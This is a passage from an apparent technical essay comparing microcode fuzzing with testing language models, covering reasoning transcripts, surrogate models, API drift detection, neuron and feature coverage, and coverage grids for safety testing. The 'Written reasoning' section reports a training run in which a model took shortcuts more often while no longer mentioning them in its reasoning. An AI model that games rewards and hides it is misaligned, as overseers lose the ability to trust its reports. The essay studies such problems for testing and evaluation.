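The formula could work even if the model described itself inaccurately, because it was fitted to examples with known answers and relied only on probabilities that tended to differ between right and wrong answers. A fuzzer needs a signal that an input has set off new activity inside the model, and a prediction that an answer is probably wrong doesn't provide one.

### Written reasoning

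Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A tester might learn more from this text than from anything else they can observe, because it describes intermediate steps in order and in ordinary language. However, outsiders usually see only part of it. OpenAI has shown summaries instead of the full text since it released o1-preview in September 2024, and Anthropic and Google began doing the same in 2025.

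The full text can be misleading too. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the training by the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement, but much of the change was in how often the text mentioned shortcuts. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

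Training shapes a model's reasoning text along with its answers. If training rewards or punishes that text, the text can change while the behaviour it is supposed to describe stays the same. Chip testers don't face this problem. A microcode counter goes up because the hooked address ran, and although the counters can disturb the processor, no process adjusts their readings to please an examiner.

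The episode was one accident at one company, and it doesn't show that written reasoning is usually unreliable. Even during that run, some of the model's shortcuts appeared in its reasoning. A tester who reads about a shortcut has good reason to investigate it, but can conclude much less when the reasoning includes none. Tool calls and final answers offer a partial check, because a shortcut that changes what the model does may appear there even if it is missing from the reasoning.

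### Open models as surrogates

If a tester can observe so little of the closed model, they might study an open one instead, as Serebryany and colleagues did with their emulator. An accessible system used this way is called a surrogate. Chlenski and colleagues, who work at Meta, tested how well findings from surrogates carry over. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, three of which were closed (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite). All eleven are older than the leading models of late 2026.

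In the main experiment, each model answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. The team recorded the log-odds between the two answers, then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. A large change means the answer depended heavily on that sentence. For each pair of models, the team fitted a straight line relating one model's figures to the other's and calculated the share of the variation it explained, from 0 to 1.

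The typical pair of models scored 0.72 on the answers but 0.45 on the effects of removing sentences. When the team removed single words instead, the second score dropped to 0.17. So two models can agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the text.

However, the size of that gap depends on which questions are included. Some of the agreement on answers arises because both models separate the questions whose correct answer is yes from those whose correct answer is no. The scores were 0.50 and 0.43 among the yes questions, and 0.41 and 0.43 among the no questions. When the team looked only at questions that both models had answered correctly, the models instead agreed more about which sentences mattered than about how confident to be.

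The comparison of internals is more discouraging for anyone hoping to rely on a surrogate, because an internal measurement can be nearly the same in two models and still reveal very little about what drives their answers. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens as it processes each new one, and researchers can record how strongly it draws on each earlier one. The open models' attention patterns matched closely, with a typical score of 0.90. Yet one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in which sentences mattered to another model, with a typical score of 0.002.

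Some surrogates worked well on some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to predict which sentence of a passage had most influenced GPT-4o. Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time in the third of cases where one sentence supported its own answer especially strongly. Chance would give 29%, and choosing by the number of words shared with the question gave 63%. In the remaining cases, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Its confidence in its answer did not help identify which predictions were reliable.

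The emulator had two advantages over these surrogates. First, it shares a public specification with the processors it stands in for, and both must carry out the documented instructions in the same way. No document specifies how two language models should arrive at an answer, even if they learned from similar text. Second, Serebryany and colleagues used the emulator only to supply tests and took the results from the chip. When a tester explains a closed model by looking inside an open one, the conclusion depends on how closely the two models resemble each other. Chlenski and colleagues did not examine the more modest use of collecting inputs that reach new activity in an open model and running them on a closed one. Their experiments also leave out open-ended writing, which is most of what people use these models for.

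### Which model is behind the name

A tester who buys a processor keeps it and decides when to update it, but a closed-weight model runs on the provider's machines, and the provider can change it between queries. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider delivers it differently. In product drift, the provider withdraws the model or replaces it with another.

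Providers have ordinary reasons for both. Large models are expensive to run, which gives providers an incentive to serve a smaller model or a quantised one, whose weights are stored with less precision (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*). Some changes are mistakes. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). Providers announce other changes where few users will look. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* reports that Together AI, a company that hosts open models, redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

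A dated model name does not guarantee a fixed configuration either. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) discusses drift behind a label such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", where the provider considers the model unchanged but its configuration may differ from the one a tester evaluated. A fuzzing campaign lasting several weeks could therefore combine results from several configurations without the tester's knowledge.

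Outsiders can often use statistics to detect when a model has changed. They can't just check whether two responses are identical, because even log-probabilities vary between identical requests, depending on what else the provider's machines are processing and which machine handles the request. In their 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues sent a model the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Their test compares an earlier batch of these replies with a later one.

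1. For each token, it averages the log-probability within each batch.
2. It takes the difference between the two averages, ignoring the sign, and averages these differences over all the tokens. Call the result *S*.
3. It mixes the replies from both batches, deals them at random into two new batches of the same size, and calculates *S* again. It does this many times.
4. It counts how often the shuffled batches gave an *S* at least as large as the real one. That fraction is the *p*-value.

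For the two tokens in the Australian example, the differences are 0.12 and 0.81, so *S* is about 0.46. If only 3 of 1,000 random shuffles give a value that high, the *p*-value is 0.003, and ordinary fluctuation is unlikely to explain the result.

The team tried the test on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. It gave a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one about 92% of the time. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. They then monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months. Each endpoint from one provider, Fireworks, changed at a rate of about twice a year.

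Where log-probabilities are unavailable, a tester can compare the text of replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared samples of text from 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with samples generated from the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 of the endpoints differed. A later method by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only one token per reply. The tester first sends many short inputs, three times each, at the setting that should always produce the most likely token, and keeps the inputs that still produce different tokens. This variation suggests that two tokens are nearly tied, in which case a tiny change to the model can change which one it produces. The tester therefore repeats these inputs later and looks for a shift in the replies. Chauvin and colleagues report that this costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest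 method that uses text alone.

Because Meta had published its model, Gao and colleagues could say that an endpoint differed from it. Zhu and colleagues' test also requires running a trusted copy locally. Nobody outside the company has such a copy of a closed-weight model, so a tester can compare the service only with its own earlier outputs. That comparison may reveal a change, but not its cause or whether the earlier version was the one advertised.

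Even a model's own past results are an uncertain reference. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) reports audits of three models on four dates about two weeks apart, comparing two reasoning-effort settings. The performance gap varied from date to date, mainly because results at the lower setting varied. An auditor relying on earlier results might have accused a reseller of cheating when the original provider's service had changed. A deceptive provider could also recognise unusual test queries and send them to the genuine model, so Zhu and colleagues designed their test to work with queries that resemble ordinary use.

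### Deeper access

Some outside evaluators can see more than the public interface shows. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send queries is unlikely to find rare failures or explain the failures they do find. The paper distinguishes several levels of further access. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as log-probabilities. White-box access covers the weights and activations, which an auditor can use to search for failures or to retrain the model and see what it is capable of. Outside-the-box access covers the training methods, the data, the documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

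Developers worry that such access will leak their weights and trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answered that an auditor could analyze the model on the developer's machines without being able to copy the weights, or work on site under the kind of legal agreement that auditors in other industries accept.

OpenAI gave an outside tester partial access in 2025, when it let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read GPT-5's full reasoning and answered a list of METR's questions about the model. Questions about training matter because of cases like the misapplied penalty at Google, where an outsider with only the finished model would have had no earlier figures to compare it with.

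*Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model described in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using. An evaluator could study one version's weights for weeks and still know little about the service the public uses a month later, unless the company discloses its changes or someone keeps checking.

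## Whether a neural network has a list of states to cover

Coverage-guided fuzzing needs a fixed list of items for its inputs to reach. Contrasting a chip's definite states with a network's continuous activations misdescribes both systems, so it does not show that only the chip can have such a list. To see what difference remains, suppose that the tester has full access to the network, including every weight and activation.

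A processor has far too many complete states to list. A single 64-bit register can hold 2⁶⁴ values, which would take about 585 years to try at a billion per second, and a processor has many registers. A neural network's activations are numbers with a limited number of digits, so the network also has a finite number of complete states, but still too many to list.

Fuzzilicon instead used a list of the 17,624 addresses in the chip's microcode that can take a hook. A micro-operation that adds two registers has one address, however many pairs of numbers it might add. Branches in ordinary software work the same way. For any input and any address on the list, the processor either ran the micro-operation there or did not, so it is clear whether the input reached that address.

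Most neural networks don't come with a list of states to cover. A dense network computes every unit for every input, so a single input reaches every unit. Counting which lines of the network's software run doesn't help, because the software performs much the same multiplications and additions whatever the input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that one randomly chosen input covered 100% of the code in most of the systems tested. A fuzzer guided by code coverage would keep that input and discard all later ones. Somebody has to decide what counts as reaching a unit before a tester can say that an input reached it.

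### Neuron coverage and its threshold

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, which counts a unit as activated if its output exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one test input. Let *N* be the set of units, *T* the set of test inputs and out(*n*, *x*) the output of unit *n* on input *x*. Then

neuron coverage = (number of units *n* in *N* with out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T*) ÷ (number of units in *N*).

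The formula printed in their paper has "for all *x*" where this one has "for at least one *x*", but their explanation and algorithm both use "at least one". With "for all", adding a test could never raise coverage.

They use a threshold because a unit with a low output has little influence on the units after it, and a unit with an output of zero has none. A unit below the threshold therefore resembles a piece of code that did not run. They illustrate this with an imaginary network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. One unit responds to noses and another to the colour red, and the network mistakes a clown for a car when both are strongly active. Ordinary tests would probably miss the fault because few pictures contain a red nose. Neuron coverage might not expose it either, because a picture of an ordinary nose and a picture of a red car would together activate both units. Both would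 then count as covered even if no one had tested a picture of a clown.

The coverage figure also depends on the threshold the tester sets. Suppose a network has three units and the tester runs it on two inputs.

| Unit | Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The next table shows what happens at four thresholds if the fuzzer tries input 1 first.

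| Threshold | Input 1 activates | Input 2 activates | Coverage after both | What the fuzzer does with input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B | A, B, C | 100% | keeps it |
| 0.25 | A, B | B | 67% | discards it |
| 0.5 | A | B | 67% | keeps it |
| 0.75 | A | nothing | 33% | discards it |

The network and the inputs are the same in every row, but coverage ranges from 33% to 100%. The last column, which matters more for a fuzzer, shows that input 2 counts as new at thresholds of 0 and 0.5 but not at 0.25 or 0.75. Nothing in the network indicates which result is right.

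Designers of ordinary fuzzers also make arbitrary choices, such as the ranges into which AFL sorts its counts. But AFL could still record which steps the program had taken without those ranges, while neuron coverage can't be measured until someone chooses a threshold.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo*, measured the effect in real language models. For text-classification tasks, they ran each model on 5,000 test inputs it had classified correctly and obtained these averages for neuron coverage.

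| Threshold | Llama-2 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96.6% | 100% | 99.1% |
| 0.50 | 60.3% | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| 0.75 | 37.1% | 83.0% | 70.1% |

The inputs cover all of BERT's units at the lowest threshold, so a fuzzer would have no new ones to find. At the highest threshold, the same inputs leave almost two-thirds of Llama-2's units uncovered.

Before setting a threshold, a tester must decide which numbers in the network to treat as units. Language models combine attention with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Ren and colleagues count outputs from both, at two points in each, but exclude the intermediate numbers that determine which tokens attention draws on. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" only for the units in the middle of a feed-forward layer. Each definition gives a list of fixed length for a given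 model, but the two lists differ.

A language model also recomputes each unit's output for every token. Ren and colleagues average these outputs over the whole input, which makes the measure less noisy and requires less computation but can hide a brief burst of activity. If a unit outputs 10 on one token and 0 on the other 99, the average is 0.1, which is below all three of their thresholds.

Graded outputs do have one advantage for a tester with full access. If the threshold is 0.5, the tester can see that an output of 0.4 came close. The tester can also use the weights to calculate the gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would change that output. DeepXplore picks a unit that no test has activated and repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the unit's output. A fuzzer that counts microcode addresses has no gradient to follow, so it can only alter its inputs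 and see what happens.

### Value ranges and covariance

DeepGauge, a family of measures from 2018, replaces the single threshold with ranges of values. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the tester first runs the training data through the network and records each unit's lowest and highest output. The tester then divides the interval between them into *k* equal sections and counts the sections that the test inputs enter:

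*k*-multisection coverage = (sections entered, added up over all units) ÷ (*k* × number of units).

Suppose the outputs of units A, B and C all ran from 0 to 1 on the training data. On the two test inputs, A's outputs fall in two sections, B's in two and C's in one, because C's other output, −0.2, lies outside the interval. With two sections per unit, coverage is 5 out of 6, or 83%. With four it is 5 out of 12, or 42%, and with ten it is 5 out of 30, or 17%. A's drop from 0.9 to 0.1 counts toward this measure but not toward neuron coverage, though the tester now has to choose *k* instead of *t*. In Ren and colleagues' classification tests, Llama-2's coverage was 98.9% with ten sections and 87.5% with a hundred.

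Other measures in the family count outputs that fall outside the training interval. Neuron boundary coverage counts those beyond either end, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above the upper end. The limits come from the training data, so the tester doesn't need to choose *t* or *k*. But the results depend on which training data the tester has, and outputs outside the interval are not unusual. Ren and colleagues' 5,000 correctly classified inputs pushed about 45% of Llama-2's units above their recorded maximum at least once.

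A measure from 2023 called NeuraL Coverage, or NLC, dispenses with the list altogether. It measures how widely the units' outputs vary across the test inputs, and how far they vary together. For units *i* and *j* in the same layer, let

cov(*i*, *j*) = average over the test inputs of (output of *i* − its mean) × (output of *j* − its mean).

In Ren and colleagues' formula, NLC is the sum, across all layers, of the absolute values of cov(*i*, *j*) for every pair of units in the same layer, including each unit paired with itself.

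For the three units above, treated as one layer, the variances of A, B and C are 0.16, 0.0225 and 0.04. The covariances between different units have absolute values of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.03, and each counts twice, as (*i*, *j*) and as (*j*, *i*). Together with the variances, they add up to about 0.56. This measure does not require the tester to choose a threshold or a number of sections, but the result is not a percentage of any whole.

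The score can also fall as testing continues. Suppose a third input produces outputs of 0.5, 0.45 and 0, exactly the averages of the first two inputs' outputs. The total drops to about 0.38, even though this combination of outputs is new. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, NLC fell in every comparison they reported when they added inputs that attack tools had altered to make the models fail. A variant called NLC+ ignores any input that would lower the score, but its result then depends on the order of the inputs.

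### On/off patterns and stored values

Some networks have a threshold built in. Many use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero, or is off, if the sum of its weighted inputs is negative and outputs the sum otherwise. Each input produces a pattern of on and off units, and a plain ReLU network computes a single linear formula for as long as the pattern stays the same. The pattern is therefore a good counterpart to a path through a program. If the three units in the example were ReLUs, input 1 would give the pattern on, on, off, because C would output zero, and input 2 would give on, on, on.

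A network with *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, which is the usual objection to listing its states for coverage. The smallest network that Pei and colleagues tested had 52 units, which allows about 4.5 quadrillion patterns. Programs can also have enormous numbers of paths, so fuzzers commonly count branches or steps between blocks instead. The corresponding list for a ReLU network would record whether each unit had been on, which is neuron coverage with a threshold of zero.

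Researchers have also proposed lists between these extremes. Guo and colleagues describe a measure that counts on/off combinations among small groups of units in the same layer. A layer of 4,096 units contains about 8.4 million pairs, each with four possible combinations, so the list would have 33.5 million entries. Groups of three would give about 92 billion. Ren and colleagues left this measure out of their study because the computation it requires grows exponentially.

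A more basic difficulty is that current language models often use smooth functions with no off position. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, uses one called SiLU:

SiLU(*z*) = *z* ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function gives 4.97 for *z* = 5, 0.73 for *z* = 1, −0.27 for *z* = −1 and −0.03 for *z* = −5. The result gets very close to zero when *z* is strongly negative, but is exactly zero only when *z* is zero, so the tester has to choose where to draw any line between on and off.

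Low outputs can also matter in such a model. A unit's final activation can be strongly negative, and Tigges and colleagues found that units had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Neuron coverage counts only outputs above a threshold, so it would miss the negative extreme.

Testers could avoid choosing a cutoff by listing every value an activation can take. Computers store activations as floating-point numbers with a fixed number of bits, so the list is finite. A 16-bit activation has at most 65,536 possible values, and an input either produces a given value or does not. A separate list for each unit in a layer of 4,096 would come to about 268 million entries in total.

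Almost any change to an input alters the last digits of many activations, so a fuzzer that tracked exact values would treat nearly every input as new and keep it. AFL avoids the same problem when it counts steps by grouping the counts into ranges. Coverage can guide a search only if it ignores most differences between inputs, and the number format doesn't show which differences matter.

### Expert routing

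Mixture-of-experts models contain something much closer to a program's branches. Some of their layers have many separate groups of units, called experts. For each token, a small component called a router picks a few experts, and only those run. An input therefore either reaches an expert or does not, as with a microcode address, so testers do not have to set a threshold. A model with 128 experts in each of 40 layers would have 5,120 entries to cover.

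A list that short could fill up very quickly. If the router picked 8 of the 128 experts for each token, evenly and at random, the chance that a particular expert received none of 100 tokens would be (120/128)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.16%. A 100-token paragraph would then leave only about 8 of the 5,120 entries unreached. Real routers don't choose evenly or at random, so some experts would take longer to reach. Counting whole sets of experts would make the list extremely long, since there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 128 in a single layer.

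It is also unclear how much the choice of expert reveals about a model's behaviour. The little evidence available comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a short report on 23 open models. The strongest activations of units inside experts fell on only a few distinct tokens, which made the units look unusually selective. In two models, however, the units looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, rather than the router, grouped the tokens. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from the way the router sorts tokens, and reaching a new expert may mean little more than that the input contained a new kind of token. The result may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

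Routing also gives no information about the parts of the model that run for every token, such as the attention layers and, in some models, an expert that is always on. Fuzzilicon similarly gets no information about simple instructions that bypass the microcode.

### Superposition and learned features

Counting units makes most sense if each one does a recognisable job. Early studies of image models found some units that didn't, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by assigning each to a combination of units.

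For example, two units could represent three concepts with the output pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Neither unit stands for a single concept, but together they identify which concept is present, provided only one is present at a time. With a threshold of 0.5, testing the first two concepts would bring neuron coverage to 100%. The third would activate neither unit, so testing it would not affect coverage.

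If concepts are spread over units in this way, a tester would want a list of concepts instead. Researchers have tried to extract one with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, called features, and then tries to rebuild the activations from them. In a common form, with *a* for the layer's activations,

features *f* = ReLU(*Wa* + *b*), and rebuilt activations *a′* = *Vf* + *c*.

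Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *V* and *c* to make |*a* − *a′*|² + λ × (sum of the features) as small as possible. The first term keeps the rebuilt *a′* close to *a*, and the second pushes most features to zero on any given input. The features look well suited to coverage because each is either zero or nonzero.

But the researcher chooses the number of features and the value of λ before training starts. A short list might have one feature for dogs, while a longer list has one for each breed. A test set of poodle pictures would then cover the short list's only dog feature but leave most of the dog features on the longer list uncovered, even though the model under test is the same.

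Doubts about learned features grew in 2025. Anthropic used similar features to trace how its Claude model arrives at answers. It reported that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it found might be artefacts of the tools. An article in its Transformer Circuits Thread called interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, "a pre-paradigmatic field still in search of the right abstractions". Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A good set of features may still exist, but a tester who adopted a set today would partly be measuring coverage of the autoencoder.

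### A return to neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had abandoned single neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata traces the confusing units in the early image model to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools, and rejects superposition as the explanation. Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

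Other recent results suggest that neurons are easier to understand than researchers had believed. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

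These findings strengthen the case for a list of neurons, because the model's design fixes the number of neurons, so researchers don't have to choose it. But a tester would still have to decide how strong an activation must be to count. Cammarata calls the 90% figure part of a working hypothesis and notes that it depends on how one treats weak activations and what one considers a single job.

The threshold could at least be based on how much the model's predictions depend on the activations. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's selected experts to zero on each pass. The model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. It might therefore seem natural to count the strongest 7.8% as "active".

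But that percentage depends on how one counts. According to inneratom-ai, the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons if the count includes the expert that is always on. If one ranks all the neurons together instead of layer by layer, keeping 12% limits the increase in loss to 2.9%. The figure also changes with the limit on the loss and with the model. Under the same limit, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rises from about 14,000 to 286,000.

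Even a neuron with an understandable job may do it in situations that a tester would want to distinguish. Shone and Dunlap describe a Llama neuron that adds the name "John" both for a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. A fuzzer that marked the neuron as covered after the first prompt would not count the second as new coverage. Microcode coverage avoids this problem for Intel's random-number instruction because its different paths have their own addresses, but nobody has equivalent addresses for a neuron's different uses.

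### What still separates the network from the chip

A complete account of a network's mechanisms would identify its working parts and what each one does, which might settle what belongs on the list. Anthropic's interpretability team made such an account its main long-term goal. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that this has proven difficult and that the team now gives more weight to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed its priorities partly because of new demands, such as investigating incidents and monitoring models that do more of their thinking without writing it down, so the change is not evidence that a full account is impossible. But as of December 2026, the team has no inventory of mechanisms to give a tester.

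Chips and networks therefore differ in the kind of list they have, rather than in whether they are discrete or continuous. Microcode has a list that comes from the system's design and whose entries have known purposes. Networks so far have no list with both properties, although Guo and colleagues tabulate more than 40 coverage measures for feedforward networks alone. Intel's engineers wrote the routine at each address for a particular purpose, and the chip's own operation determines whether an input reaches it. Experts and ReLU units also come from the design, but training determines what they do. Learned features and strongly active neurons are meant to track what the network is doing, but researchers choose how many features there are or how much activity counts.

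This difference is smaller than it first appears, because Lenzen and colleagues also chose their list, based on what they could observe. It could shrink further as interpretability improves. A somewhat arbitrary list could still guide a search well if inputs that reach new entries cause failures more often than other inputs do, but only experiments can show whether they do.

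## Coverage measures built from a model's inputs and outputs

A tester who can't see a model's activations can still count the inputs tried, the answers returned and, for a model that uses tools, the tools it called. Each count can serve as a coverage proxy, a measure used in place of internal coverage. Researchers have studied these proxies comparatively little. Guo and colleagues class only 12.7% of the coverage measures in their survey as black-box, and most of those apply to image classifiers.

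The proxies differ in how much they depend on the system under test. Microcode coverage records what the chip did. A grid of input types covers only what the tester tried, so the model's behavior doesn't affect it. Measures based on outputs and tool calls fall in between, because they depend on what the model does but capture only the visible result.

| What the tester counts | Who chose the list | What 100% would mean |
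|---|---|---|
| Spread of inputs in an embedding space | the makers of the embedding network, through its training | nothing, unless the tester divides the space into regions |
| Combinations of input attributes | the tester | the tests include every listed combination |
| Cells in a grid of topics and risks | the tester, often from a published taxonomy | every cell has at least one test |
| Output classes and borderline cases | the classifier's designers, plus a cutoff from the tester | the tests include every class and every boundary |
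| Tools an agent called | the agent's developer | the agent called every tool at least once |
| Paths an agent took | nobody, so the tester estimates the total | the tests produced as many paths as the estimate |

### Spread in an embedding space

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input. Similar inputs usually get similar lists. Each list marks a point in a space, so a tester can measure how widely a set of tests is spread. "How do I reset my password?" and "I forgot my login" would lie close together, and a question about frost damage to tomatoes would lie far from both.

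Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, measured this spread for images. They ran each test image through VGG-16, a separate network trained on more than 14 million labelled pictures, and used activations from one of its late layers as the image's features. If *V* is a table with one row of features for each test, and *V*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, then

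geometric diversity = det(*V* × *V*ᵀ).

The determinant, det, gives the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the rows of *V*. Two tests with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square of area 1 and score 1. Two near-duplicates at (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) span a thin parallelogram of area 0.1 and score 0.01. An exact duplicate makes the score zero, so the team removes duplicates first.

This calculation doesn't run the model under test, so any outsider can do it, but two very different models get the same score from the same tests. No score marks coverage as complete, and the score can fall when the tester adds a new kind of input. For example, tests at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) score 1. Adding a third test at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which goes in a direction that neither of the others did, lowers the score to 0.25. Geometric diversity is therefore better for comparing test sets of equal size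 than for deciding whether to keep one more test.

Dividing the space into regions lets testers report coverage as a percentage. Guo and colleagues describe two such measures for images. Both learn a compact representation of the training data, divide each of its dimensions into sections, and count the combinations of sections that the tests reach. Testers of closed-weight models rarely have the training data. For applications built on language models, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, propose clustering prompts by their embeddings and checking that the tests include every cluster. The clusters come from prompts already collected, so this check does not reveal kinds of request that are missing from the collection. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system that generates tests for 314 risk categories and compares the spread of the system's prompts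 with that of a human-written test set, so the comparison omits anything the human writers overlooked.

### Combinations of attributes

A tester can instead describe inputs by attributes such as language, tone and length, and count the combinations tried, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes requests to an in-car assistant with 13 attributes, including the type of venue, the price and the amount of slang, which give 11,664,000 combinations. At five seconds per test, trying each one once would take 675 days.

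Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering combinations of only a few attributes at a time. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that a *t*-way covering array is a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any *t* attributes, and that this approach assumes most failures involve only a few attributes. Three yes-or-no attributes have eight full combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs: no-no-no, no-yes-yes, yes-no-yes and yes-yes-no. These tests would miss a failure that occurs only when all three attributes are "yes".

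The meaning of covering "all the pairs" depends on how the tester divides the input into attributes. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures, using five ways to degrade the picture and five ways to degrade the wording of the question, each at four strengths. Every item therefore had 20 altered pictures and 20 altered questions, which combine in 400 ways. If the two attributes are the version of the picture and the version of the question, covering all pairs takes all 400 tests. If method and strength count as separate attributes, making four in total, 25 tests are enough to cover every pair of values, although those tests cover only about 6% of the pairs under the first definition.

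Wan and Wang ran all 400 combinations, so they could check what a smaller set would have missed. In one case, a model correctly answered "Black" when either the picture was slightly blurred or the question contained a few wrong characters, but answered "Brown" when both changes were made. Two Qwen models failed at least one combined test on 26–29% of the questions for which they had passed all 40 single-change tests. They failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions, so the problem would barely have affected an average score. The 25-test arrays each had full pairwise coverage but exposed only 53–57% of the affected questions.

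### Grids of topics and risks

In *ASTRAL*, a paper on safety testing, Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) combine 14 safety categories, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques into a grid of 420 cells. They took the categories from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers about harmful topics, and the styles and techniques from the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench. They note that a model may be safe in one language and unsafe in another, but leave adding language to the grid as a possible extension.

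Members of the same group used this grid in January 2025 to test a pre-release version of OpenAI's closed-weight model o3-mini. In *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) report that they put 24 tests in every cell, 10,080 in all, and confirmed 87 unsafe answers by hand. The interface rejected 4,491 of the tests, about 45%, as policy violations. The team counted these as safe, but suspected that a filter had stopped them before they reached the model. The grid was 100% full even though the model may never have processed nearly half of the tests, whereas a microcode counter would have stayed at zero for an input that never ran on the chip.

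Counting a blocked request as safe makes sense if the released version of the model has the same filter. Arrieta and colleagues did not know whether it would, and recommended that OpenAI rerun the blocked tests if it did not.

Their results also varied within cells that were already full. In the category for controversial topics and politics, tests written in November 2024 produced 4 unsafe answers out of 270. Tests written from January 2025 produced 29 out of 450, about four times the rate. The team suggests that references to recent political events may explain the increase. The grid had no attribute for the events a question mentions, so both sets of tests filled the same cells.

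### A failure inside a full grid

Suppose a city council wants to put a chatbot on its website. Its testers list 10 topics, such as housing and local tax, and 12 user situations, such as being new to the city or facing eviction. They write five questions, all in English, for each of the 120 combinations of topic and situation, so coverage is 100%. The chatbot answers all 600 questions correctly.

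After launch, the chatbot gives the wrong appeal deadline to tenants facing eviction who write in Polish. The cell for housing and eviction already had five passing tests. The failure depends on a third attribute, language, which nobody had listed.

If the council had listed four languages, the same 600 tests would have produced a very different figure.

| Items on the list | Total | Reached by the 600 tests | Coverage |
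|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Topic and situation | 120 | 120 | 100% |
| Topic, situation and language | 480 | 120 | 25% |
| The same, divided into short and long conversations | 960 | 120 | 12.5% |
| Pairs of values among topic, situation and language | 208 | 142 | 68% |

The tests and the chatbot are the same in every row. The fourth row assumes that all the test conversations were short. In the last row, the 208 pairs consist of 120 pairs of topic and situation, 40 of topic and language, and 48 of situation and language. The English tests cover all 120 of the first kind, 10 of the second and 12 of the third.

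The testers could raise the pairwise figure to 100% by translating questions until every topic and every situation appeared in all four languages. They could do this with only one language per cell, and the eviction cell would then have a one-in-four chance of being in Polish. If they instead left the language to chance and one question in 50 were in Polish, the five questions in that cell would include a Polish one only about 10% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵).

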